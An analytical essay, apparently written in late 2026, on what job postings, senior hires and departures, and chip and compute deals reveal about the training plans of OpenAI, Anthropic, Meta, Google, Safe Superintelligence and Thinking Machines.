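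The chip teams offer a small natural test of whether job postings reveal a lab's future products. OpenAI was hiring chip designers in March and unveiled its chip in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026). The postings correctly indicated that OpenAI was working on a chip, but designing one takes much longer than three months, so the new recruits were probably meant to get the first chip into production or to work on the next one.

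Anthropic had no chip openings in March, and Denain and Hutcheson took this to mean that it wasn't developing chips. Reuters reported in April that the company was considering it. The Decoder reports that by July Anthropic had recruited several chip engineers, including Clive Chan, who had worked on chips at Tesla and OpenAI. In August the company confirmed that it was building and hiring for a chip team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. Denain and Hutcheson may have been right at the time. But Anthropic seems to have recruited the team's first members privately and advertised for the rest later, so anyone relying on its careers page would have learned of the project months after readers of the news did.

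The newsletter's author made a bolder inference about OpenAI, which had seven research postings and 31 openings for product engineers. The low number of research postings might mean that the research teams were full, that OpenAI was recruiting researchers privately, or that "the research phase is over and it's time to ship". The author thought the product openings suggested the last of these.

This inference didn't hold up, since Brockman said about two years of research went into Spud. Full teams or private recruitment better explain why there were only seven postings. Someone who had instead taken the low number as a sign of scaling would have been partly right, because OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run, but they would have missed the pre-training research that went on alongside it.

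### When AI does more of the work

All these readings assume that a lab has to hire more people to do more research, which is becoming less true at Anthropic. By September 2026, Claude was writing 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and Mint reports that revenue per employee had reached $6.6 million over the previous 12 months, up from $1.4 million.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published that October, was *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August the AI agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organizations. If so, the postings most useful for detecting a search for new methods may also be the ones that AI distorts most.

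Junior jobs have been the first to decline. Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9%, and postings for junior jobs dropped especially sharply after December 2025. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. These percentages also exaggerate the decline, because if total technical hiring had tripled, the number of juniors hired would have stayed the same.

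AI also changes the mix of jobs a lab advertises, because it helps some employees more than others. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose by a factor of 5.1, while deals per salesperson rose by a factor of 1.7. With those gains, a lab with 100 engineers and 50 salespeople that wanted five times as much code and five times as many deals would already have enough engineers, but would need 147 salespeople. It would advertise 97 sales jobs and no engineering jobs, even though it planned to expand both activities equally. Real labs are nowhere near this extreme, partly because more code isn't necessarily better code, as Wilmers and colleagues admit. But some of the growth in go-to-market's share could come from this effect rather than from a lab's priorities.

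*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes using such changes to track how far AI has taken over AI research. It treats a fall in the number of researchers, or a rise in computing's share of R&D spending, as a sign of more automation. But a lab that had settled on a recipe and was scaling it might also have fewer researchers and more chips. The paper also suggests tracking how much computing a lab uses to run models internally. That could separate the two cases, because a lab that has automated its research needs a lot of inference for its AI researchers. Anthropic doesn't disclose this figure, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it.

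The effect of AI agents on job postings in the wider economy is still small. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studied 34.8 million American postings by listed companies. It measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with the growth in agents' use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7%.

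The method leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time, and share prices measure exposure only indirectly. The fall was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and Borri and colleagues found no statistically significant fall for senior ones. An opening for an experienced pre-training researcher therefore probably means much the same as it did two years ago, while the absence of a junior post is weaker evidence of a lab's plans than it was then.

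American labs ask for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese labs for 1.6, according to Wu and colleagues. But Chinese companies recruit heavily on university campuses, so the gap doesn't measure how much work they have given to AI. It makes more sense to compare a lab with its own past than with labs in another country.

The wording of postings may also become less informative. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on expertise in a particular technical field. A lab hiring a generalist to direct a group of agents has less reason to name the method they will work on. Postings for specialists are still detailed. In its chip posting, for example, Anthropic asked for people who had personally helped to finish and ship a semiconductor design, but also for someone who could make high-stakes decisions independently.

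## Meta and Google: what the hiring and loss of senior researchers showed

Outsiders usually learn of senior hires from memos, leaks and the researchers' own posts rather than careers pages. Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 is especially well documented. The company had released its Llama 4 models to a poor reception that April and kept delaying the largest, Behemoth. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's whole AI organization.

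| Date | What Meta did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Bought 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief, Alexandr Wang | $14.3 billion |
| 30 June 2025 | Set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and named 11 recruits | Typical offer about $200 million over four years |
| 14 July 2025 | Announced the Prometheus and Hyperion clusters | "Hundreds of billions of dollars" |
| October 2025 | Cut jobs in its older research group, FAIR, and in product and infrastructure teams | About 600 jobs |
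| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model | Size not announced |
| May 2026 | Moved engineers to making reinforcement learning tasks | About 3,000 people |
| October 2026 | Released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, trained at Prometheus | Larger than Muse Spark |

The Scale stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta was mostly paying for Wang, some of his staff and a closer relationship with a supplier of training data. The figure for a typical offer comes from Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, a study by SemiAnalysis. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.)

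If all 11 recruits accepted $200 million each over four years, they would cost Meta $550 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $64 to $72 billion it planned to spend on data centers and other capital projects in 2025. With that much going into chips, even a small chance of avoiding one failed training run could justify the salaries, so the pay alone doesn't show that Meta was confident in any particular method.

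### What a researcher takes to a new lab

Researchers who change labs have to leave code and data behind, but they remember which experiments failed, which warning signs matter in a long training run, and how far to trust a result from a small model. Little of this tacit knowledge appears in published papers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes it as judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments.

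Behemoth is an example of what can happen when a lab risks a very large run without a recipe. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier text. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers the start of each block had no access to earlier blocks. A model that reasons in writing often fills more than one block, so it could lose track of its reasoning at the boundary. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem. Partway through the run, Meta also changed how the model assigned text to its specialized sub-networks and switched to data from its own new web crawler. The team struggled to clean that data.

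OpenAI had learned a similar lesson with GPT-4.5. Its researchers measured progress partly on the company's private code, which they assumed the model had never seen. During the training run they discovered that some of that code had come from public sources, so the model was reproducing it from memory. One of Meta's recruits, Ji Lin, had worked on GPT-4.5, and anyone who went through this would know to check for it at their next lab.

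Methods change quickly, so a recruit's last project is usually a better clue than their most famous one. Fortune (2025) published Zuckerberg's memo, which lists the past work of 11 recruits. Eight had worked on reasoning models, six of them at OpenAI and two at Google. The other three specialized in image generation, voice, and running finished models. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, so the recruits' experience suggests that it wanted to catch up using a method that already worked elsewhere. An outsider could not have inferred this from the number of hires alone.

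This evidence may be weaker than the number of recruits suggests, because well-known researchers attract their former colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recruit is twice as likely to have reasoning experience if Meta wanted a known method as if it wanted a new one. Eight independent recruits with that experience would multiply the odds that Meta wanted a known method by 2⁸, or 256. If the six from OpenAI came as a group and count as one, the factor falls to 2³, or 8.

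The list also includes only people who said yes. Zuckerberg had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which was looking for new methods, and some senior people at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars. If Safe Superintelligence had accepted, outsiders might have concluded that Meta was looking for new methods, even though Zuckerberg's intentions would have been the same.

### What people thought Meta was doing

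Most analysts at the time thought Meta was buying knowledge of a training method that worked. Patel and colleagues expected the recruits to close much of the gap in reasoning, and thought Meta had bought into Scale to fix its problems with data and testing. The Decoder (2025) also saw the Scale deal as a sign that Meta was prioritizing data and infrastructure over better model design. *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans* (Jones, 2025) used the recruits' résumés to predict that Meta would build reasoning models that handle voice and images, to compete with OpenAI's products.

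Some evidence supported the other view. Zuckerberg's memo said Meta would keep developing Llama and, in parallel, "start research on our next generation of models". In March 2026, Meta created a separate applied AI unit. According to Fortune (2026), many people saw this as a hedge that would keep product work moving while Wang pursued longer-term research.

The October job cuts fit the first view better. Meta cut jobs at FAIR, which Yann LeCun had founded in 2013 to do fundamental research, but not at TBD Lab, the group that builds its large language models. Fortune (2025) reported that TBD Lab was still hiring. If Meta had mainly wanted new ideas, it would have had a reason to protect FAIR. However, it also cut product and infrastructure staff, and Wang justified the cuts by saying that a smaller team would make decisions faster.

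LeCun left soon afterwards. He thinks large language models are a dead end for superintelligence, and had been working on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves. He complained that the new hires were "completely LLM-pilled" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*). He was hardly neutral, since he had lost an internal argument and had to report to Wang. But he was in a good position to know what the recruits believed, and their résumés support his claim.

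### What Meta then released

Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training, with changes to architecture, optimization and data. To test the "new recipe", it trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results and compared the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. It found that the new method needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick. It also reported that reinforcement learning now gave "smooth, predictable gains", and called Muse Spark the first step on a scaling ladder, with larger models already in development.

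This is close to the definition of a recipe, and its ingredients look familiar. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a version that anyone can download, with 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are used at a time. Most modern language models use this sparse design, called a mixture of experts. So Meta's recruits seem to have rebuilt a known kind of method rather than invented a different one, though a good deal of research may have gone into the details.

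The tenfold saving is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline, Maverick, was a poor model that Meta had trained partly on the outputs of the flawed Behemoth. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but these presumably don't include OpenAI's and Anthropic's private models.

Judging Meta's hiring by its first product, Muse Spark, would have been misleading. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis study, shows the model trailing two free Chinese models of about the same date on most benchmarks. The study still predicted that Meta would improve quickly and might match OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 if things went well.

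Muse Wonder came close to that in October. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes part of the gain to larger base models. Meta plotted scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training against scores on tasks it hadn't, and Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than an earlier Muse Spark model's results would have predicted. Griffin's *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) quotes Wang as saying the lab had already begun work on "larger and more scaled models".

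The analysts who thought Meta was buying a working recipe were therefore mostly right. Jones was right too, but the prediction was fairly safe because nearly every leading lab was building models of that kind. This doesn't prove that the recruits caused the improvement, since Meta doesn't say who contributed what, and Muse Wonder also benefited from a new gigawatt-scale data center. The recruits probably deserve more of the credit for Muse Spark's efficiency, which extra chips can't explain.

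The recruits' knowledge also took a long time to produce results. Meta took nine months to release a first model and more than 15 to release a large one, whereas Zuckerberg had aimed in his memo to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Researchers who know that a method works at OpenAI may still be unable to predict how it will work with Meta's data, software and chips.

The evidence gave less support to the idea that the applied unit was a hedge. An internal memo had called the unit "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". According to Kan and colleagues, about 3,000 engineers were going to make practice tasks for reinforcement learning full-time. That is a stronger sign of scaling than any of the job postings for similar work, because a company would be unlikely to move so many people unless it expected the training method to keep improving its models. Because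 the engineers already worked at Meta, the move would not have shown up on its careers page.

### Before the chips or after the failure?

A lab that hires people shortly before new chips arrive is probably preparing to use the chips, and one that hires just after a disappointing model is probably repairing its methods. Meta's hiring fit both patterns, so the dates alone don't show why it hired.

Meta had committed to some of its new data centers before Llama 4 came out. Patel and colleagues report that it broke ground on Hyperion, in Louisiana, at the end of 2024. In the second half of that year it leased more future capacity than any other large cloud or internet company, mostly in Ohio, where Prometheus is. The clusters therefore can't have been a response to Llama 4's failure, although the hiring probably was. Zuckerberg announced the clusters two weeks after his memo about the recruits,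 which made the clusters and the hiring look like parts of a single decision.

In mid-2025, Meta thus had enormous clusters on the way and no training method good enough to use on them. This gave it a strong reason to buy a known method, since it might not have found a new one before the chips arrived.

The order of the releases also suggests that Meta meant to fix its training recipe before scaling it up. By December 2025 its lab probably had about a million H100-equivalents, according to a rather uncertain estimate by Epoch AI, so a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason it began with a smaller model. It seems to have wanted to test the recipe before committing to a large run.

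In July 2026 Kan and colleagues said that any of three events would make them lose confidence in Meta's effort: a long contract to sell computing that Meta couldn't take back, the closure of the new task-making group, or the loss of its top researchers. Writing such a list in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad sign afterwards. On the first event, the Hindustan Times reported in the autumn that Meta had considered giving chips to Anthropic but had decided against it for the time being.

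### Other reasons to hire stars

Meta may have wanted to keep these people from its rivals, or at least to make them more expensive. Patel and colleagues thought Zuckerberg was hurting competitors by raising their cost per employee, even when his offers failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman did hint to his staff that the company was rethinking pay. The recruits' specialties are weak evidence of Meta's motive, because the people OpenAI would least like to lose in 2025 were also the ones who could build reasoning models. Their later work is better evidence, because they rebuilt Meta's training from the ground up, which a company hiring only to deprive its rivals would not need.

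Zuckerberg also had to think about investors. On an earnings call in July 2025, he told them that he was building an "elite, talent-dense team", Fortune (2025) reports. Investors do care about AI staffing, and Google's shares fell 4% on the day in August 2026 when it changed the leadership of its AI lab. This motive probably explains some of the publicity, including a memo that named each recruit's former projects, but not why Meta moved 3,000 engineers to work that some of them reportedly found mind-numbing.

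Meta was certainly copying others to some extent. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back one star researcher, Noam Shazeer, and Meta modelled its quick, tent-like data centers on xAI's approach. But a company can copy a rival's way of hiring whether it is scaling or searching. These motives all make the size of a hiring spree weaker evidence of a training plan, but they have less effect on what can be learned from the recruits' previous work.

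### Why Noam Shazeer left Google

Shazeer co-invented the transformer and co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models. In June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. In their statements, Shazeer called the decision difficult, Google thanked him, and Altman wrote that hiring him had "only" taken ten years, but none of them mentioned computing.

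That autumn the Wall Street Journal, in the story republished by the Hindustan Times, reported that Shazeer had told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favor of another project. He left shortly afterwards. A dispute like this is evidence of how a company divides its chips among its own projects, which outsiders normally can't see. When there aren't enough chips, giving them to one team means refusing another, so the decision shows managers' priorities more reliably than a speech does.

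The story doesn't identify either project or give the size of the cut. Google could have moved chips from a search for new methods to a large Gemini run, or the reverse. An outsider would need to know which project got the chips to infer anything about Google's training plans from the cut.

Other reports suggest that Google favored Gemini over long-term research when allocating computing. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, wanted to build AI that understands images better after Gemini failed to tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) that he concluded he would have to leave to get the computing he needed. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was reportedly frustrated by how little computing went to long-term research. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder,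 sometimes overrode the formal process to move computing to projects he favored. He had also urged staff to go "all in" on Gemini, according to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*.

SemiAnalysis read the August reshuffle differently. It concluded that Gemini had been competing with Google's cloud business for chips and had lost. Google did have a strong incentive to serve paying customers, with more than $460 billion of contracted cloud work still to deliver. But if Gemini had been severely short of computing, its next flagship model should have fallen further behind. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had the same score as GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which counts against the claim that the shortage was severe.

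A team can also lose chips while its lab gains them. Suppose a lab's computing grows from 100 units to 150, and the flagship model's share rises from 60 units to 120, which leaves everyone else with 30 units instead of 40. Researchers outside the flagship project would correctly report a 25% cut, even though the lab had 50% more computing than before. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could also be telling the truth when he says he makes sure DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models.

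Leaks about such disputes are selective, because people who lost chips have more reason to complain than people who received them. People who leave also have some choice over which reason they give, and needing more computing power is a more flattering reason than being offered more money. Dai's version suits someone who left to pursue his own idea. In Shazeer's case, OpenAI was preparing to go public, which could have made its offer very valuable, and Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI had wanted him long before the dispute. The cut may have been the final trigger or only one of several reasons.

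Shazeer's new job is also some evidence about OpenAI's plans. He went there to research methods of building models, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 11 weeks after he announced the move, and its training run probably took at least 90 days, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired him for that run. It was probably already looking for methods for later models while it finished its largest run to date.

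## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: two young labs sign for much more computing

OpenAI, Google and Meta divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no customers, so any computing it buys must go to developing models. In July 2026 SSI arranged to increase its computing about tenfold, eight months after its chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, had argued that it already had enough for its research.

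### Why Sutskever thought $3 billion was enough

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that SSI was "squarely an 'age of research' company". He said researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent about five years mostly scaling up pre-training, and now needed new ideas again. His own ideas were about why people learn to generalize from far fewer examples than models need. He wanted to investigate them "and see if they are indeed promising or not", which suggests that SSI was still searching for an approach.

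SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Patel asked how a lab with, say, 50 ideas could tell which one was the next transformer without as much computing as its larger rivals. Sutskever answered that those rivals raise far more money but have earmarked much of it for inference, and that their products also take up staff and research time. He thought the difference in what was left for research was much smaller. A lab doing something different, he added, doesn't need the largest possible scale to show that its approach works. He said SSI had enough computing "to convince ourselves and anyone else".

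But Patel's figure for OpenAI's experiments, $5 to $6 billion a year, was more than SSI had raised in total. The figure already excludes inference, the main expense Sutskever subtracted when comparing the labs. His remaining argument was that OpenAI splits its experiments among many lines of work.

This reply is reasonable up to a point. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on computing for one line of research, its $3 billion would run out in three years even if it paid no salaries. OpenAI would spend about the same on each line if it divided its experiments evenly among five or six. But OpenAI can move computing from one line to another, as it did when it closed Sora, so SSI could keep up on a single idea only as long as no large lab took the same idea seriously.

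If SSI split that yearly budget evenly among Patel's 50 ideas, each would get $20 million. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that buys about 9 million chip-hours, more than 20 times what Khatri and colleagues used for their study of reinforcement learning methods. SSI could therefore test many ideas on models with several billion parameters. But small tests can favor the wrong method, and SSI could afford to test only a few favorites at a much larger size. Sutskever accepted that more computing helps a lab build the best possible system, but denied that a lab needs it to find out whether an idea is correct.

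If Patel was right, SSI may have signed the July deal because it needed more computing to find out which of its ideas were good, rather than because one had already passed its tests.

### What SSI got from Nvidia

Nvidia announced its investment in SSI on 27 July 2026 without giving a sum. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes a post in which SSI said the money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months". SSI also said in the post that its research had become worth scaling. The chips are Vera Rubin systems, which succeed Blackwell and had reached full production that month.

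Most later reports put Nvidia's investment in SSI at $5 billion, but 24tv.ua's *Nvidia инвестирует миллиарды в стартап Ильи Суцкевера, создающего "безопасный" сверхумный ИИ* cites a TechCrunch report whose source said only that it was several billion. Estimates of SSI's total funding are either $7 billion or $8 billion. SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025, so $8 billion is probably right if Nvidia invested $5 billion.

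Nobody outside SSI knows how much computing it had before the deal, so its new total can't be calculated from the tenfold increase, but it can be roughly estimated from the money. At Dario Amodei's estimate of $10 to $15 billion a year for a gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for between a third and a half of a gigawatt for one year. The roughly 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. SSI could therefore afford a training run as large as Astra's, which it probably couldn't before.

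*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicts that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028. The forecast ranges from 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts, so SSI's future capacity is still very uncertain even after the announcement.

In 2025 SSI still relied mainly on Google's TPU chips for its research, and Google was reportedly providing them "in significant quantities", according to The Decoder. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor, so both rival chip suppliers now own part of SSI.

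SSI is small for the amount of money involved, with about 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. FutureSearch could publicly identify only two of them as former senior staff of the three largest labs, and it expects that number to reach three by August 2027. SSI seems to want to be small. Its co-founder Daniel Levy wrote after the deal that deep learning happens when a small team "operates a big computer".

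Co-founder Daniel Gross's move to Meta is weak evidence about SSI's research. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he refused but Gross "in some sense said yes". Nobody else left SSI for Meta. If the staff had lost faith in the research, more of them would probably have gone.

### The model that didn't appear in August

On 26 August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a claim by Gavin Baker that SSI's first model was days away. Baker founded Atreides, a fund that has invested in SSI. The Hebrew version, Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, gives the deadline as the end of August. By early December there was no public sign of a release, and FutureSearch, in forecasts that mention events as late as 16 October, treats SSI as a lab that has released nothing.

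Globes also relayed claims from unnamed experts that the model could change its own weights while reading a document. Today's models can't do this; they hold new information in a temporary window and lose it when the conversation ends. The Hebrew version names a University of Toronto researcher who said he had tried a remarkable model with apparently unlimited context, but he attributed it only to an anonymous company. This is thin evidence, partly because Sutskever had already told Patel that he imagined superintelligence as an eager student who goes out and learns each job. Anyone who had heard that interview could have guessed that SSI was working on continual learning.

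If SSI had released a strong model in August, that would have been good evidence that it had a working method, because it would have had to train the model before most of the new chips arrived. The lack of a release is much weaker evidence that SSI lacked one, because Baker may have been wrong about the date or SSI may have kept the model to itself.

SSI's founders originally planned a "straight shot", building superintelligence without selling weaker models along the way. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". He had come to think the public needs to see powerful AI to understand it, and he might also change course if superintelligence took a long time. According to Globes, some investors were also pressing him to show progress. So SSI could release a model because the research had worked, because Sutskever wanted people to see it, or because investors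 were getting impatient.

### Four explanations for the deal

The table lists what to expect under each explanation in the year after the deal. These predictions are judgments, because SSI has not published its delivery schedule or hiring plans.

| Explanation | Delivery of chips | Hiring | Releases by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI has a validated method and plans a large run | One connected cluster, by a firm date | Engineers for large clusters, data and testing, some months before the chips arrive | Probably none from the large run; perhaps a smaller model |
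| SSI wants to do larger experiments | In stages, each useful on arrival | A few more researchers | None, or a research demonstration |
| SSI took the chips while they were on offer | As early as possible, with spare capacity rented out | Little change | None |
| Nvidia wanted to win a customer from Google | Early in Vera Rubin's production | Engineers to move SSI's software off TPUs | None needed, but joint publicity |

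The release column is of limited use, because if SSI has released no model by July 2027, that will be only weak evidence about whether its method works. If the last chips arrive in late July 2027 and SSI then starts a run of 90 to 165 days, as long as GPT-4.5's is thought to have taken, the run will end between late October 2027 and early January 2028. SSI could start sooner with some of the chips.

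The best evidence that SSI has a validated method is that Sutskever changed what he said. In November he told Patel that if his ideas turned out to be correct, "then I think we will have something worthy". In July he said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". He could easily have claimed success in November, when Patel was asking sceptical questions, but he didn't. This makes the later claim somewhat more credible than a routine press-release quotation, though he also had no computing deal to announce then.

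However, "worthy of scaling up" is a lower standard than having a recipe. Sutskever could honestly say it about a method that had worked on small models, even if he couldn't predict how well it would work on a large one.

**Larger experiments.** A lab in that position would want to try the method at a larger size, and a tenfold increase in computing fits that aim. The total doesn't show how large the next run will be, because that also depends on the share of computing the run gets. Suppose SSI's largest run used to take a tenth of its computing. The next one will be ten times larger if it also takes a tenth, and 50 times larger if it takes half.

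**SSI may have signed because the capacity was available.** It would have had to move its software from TPUs to Nvidia's chips, which is a lot of work for about 50 people. If it had a finished method and was in a hurry, buying more TPUs would have been simpler, but Google may not have had enough to spare. Google had promised Anthropic a huge number of TPUs and was about to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX to serve its own customers. Chip rents were also rising quickly, and Nvidia was offering money along with the chips, so SSI had good reason to accept even if it wasn't sure what it would run.

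Sutskever's long timeline makes this explanation a little less likely. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A lab that expects to wait that long would usually want to keep its cash and buy better chips later. The clearest evidence for this explanation would be SSI renting out its new chips in 2027.

**A customer won from Google.** The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* says the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google as a rival chip supplier. This explains why Nvidia made the offer but not why SSI accepted it, so it could be true alongside any of the other three explanations. It still weakens the case that SSI had validated a method, because if Nvidia had its own reason to make a generous offer in July, SSI's research need not have changed that month.

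SSI probably had a method that had worked at a small scale and wanted to find out whether it would keep working at larger scales. It may well intend to follow this with a very large run. There is only weak evidence that it could already predict how such a run would turn out.

### How much is Nvidia's private look worth?

Nvidia said it entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. That access could matter a lot, because investors in such labs have very little else to go on. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), which republishes a translated study by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, compares these labs to biotechnology start-ups, which also spend years on research before they sell anything. Biotechnology investors, however, can check progress at each stage of clinical trials, and AI labs have no equivalent. Nvidia also trains its own language models,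 such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it presumably has people who could judge what SSI showed them.

But Nvidia also sells the chips, and according to Globes, SSI will probably return the investment by buying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia invests $5 billion, SSI spends $4 billion of it on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Nvidia would make $2.4 billion in profit from the sale. It would break even if its shares in SSI kept only 52% of their value, whereas an ordinary investor would need them to keep all of it. Nvidia could therefore sensibly invest with a much lower opinion of SSI's research than an ordinary investor would need.

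This objection is weaker because chips are scarce. If Nvidia could have sold the same systems to another buyer at the same price, it gained no extra profit by selling them to SSI, and it should have judged the investment much as any other investor would. Its remaining special interest would be getting a famous researcher to switch from Google's chips, which might be worth something but is hard to price.

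A bigger problem is that Nvidia supports many labs. It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and FutureSearch lists it as an investor in Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data. Nvidia doesn't need to believe that all these labs have the right method. It had already invested in SSI in 2025, before the private look it announced. The amount has grown, since SSI's entire 2025 funding round was only about $2 billion.

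Suppose Nvidia would have made this deal with probability 0.6 after seeing a method that clearly worked, and 0.4 after seeing one that was only promising. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so the deal would raise an outsider's probability that the method worked from 50% to 60%. These numbers are guesses, but a much higher ratio would be hard to defend.

Nvidia and Sutskever are also presumably judging from the same experiments. If those experiments mislead them about how the method will behave on a larger model, both will be wrong.

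The price Nvidia paid for its SSI shares would be much better evidence than the purchase itself. SSI was valued at $32 billion in its 2025 round. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at that valuation, it got about 13.5% of the company. At a $100 billion valuation, it got less than 5%. A wish to sell chips would be a poor explanation for paying so much more per share after seeing the research. Neither company has disclosed the price.

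Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was excited to see what breakthroughs SSI "will discover" with the new chips. His wording fits a lab that is about to run larger experiments slightly better than one that has finished them, though suppliers often say such things.

### The same chips at Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In March 2026 the lab agreed with Nvidia to use at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. It also expanded a multibillion-dollar contract with Google Cloud to get computing for reinforcement learning.

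| | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Money raised | About $8 billion | Over $2 billion |
| Nvidia agreement | Tenfold increase within a year | At least 1 gigawatt from early 2027 |
| Staff | About 50 | About 200 |
| Products | None | Tinker and Inkling |
| Computing at the end of 2028, FutureSearch's middle forecast | 0.29 gigawatts | 0.9 gigawatts |
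| First frontier model, FutureSearch's middle forecast | April 2031 | January 2032 |

FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index. If a lab doesn't release its models, FutureSearch relies on credible reports and the judgment of independent experts.

Thinking Machines has disclosed much of its method. Its first model, Inkling, came out on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a standard mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and trained a smaller version with "a similar recipe". The company acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available but says it is a good starting point for customers to adapt. They can do so with Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (training an existing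 model further for a particular purpose).

A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations for each active parameter and each token. For Inkling, this gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

or about a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If Vera Rubin chips do at least as much computing per watt as the GB200, a gigawatt of them running for 90 days at 25% utilisation could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations. That is some 200 times what Inkling needed. Even if two-fifths of the gigawatt went to cooling and other overheads, the figure would still be more than 100.

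Thinking Machines isn't necessarily planning a model 200 times larger. At Amodei's prices, $2 billion would pay for less than two and a half months of a gigawatt, so the company must be counting on customers, new investors or its suppliers to pay for most of the computing. FutureSearch's forecasts are hard to reconcile. It expects the company to be using 0.9 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but to have raised $8.8 billion in total, which wouldn't pay for a year of that computing. Its range for the computing goes as low as 0.15 gigawatts, so much of the gigawatt may arrive late or not at all.

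Customers could use a large part of the computing that Thinking Machines does receive, because every company that fine-tunes a model on Tinker needs chips for the fine-tuning and more to run the finished model. Unlike at SSI, an outsider can't rule this out.

The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that Thinking Machines used other labs' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi, to help make some of the early post-training data for Inkling. The company plans to use only its own post-training data for the next model. This is better evidence than the contract that it is preparing to train another model, though it doesn't reveal how large that model will be.

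The staff numbers are harder to use. Thinking Machines has about four times as many people as SSI and has been hiring faster, but partly to replace people who left, including two co-founders who went to OpenAI in January 2026 during a wave of departures. It also has products to support, so SSI could do an enormous training run and still employ fewer people.

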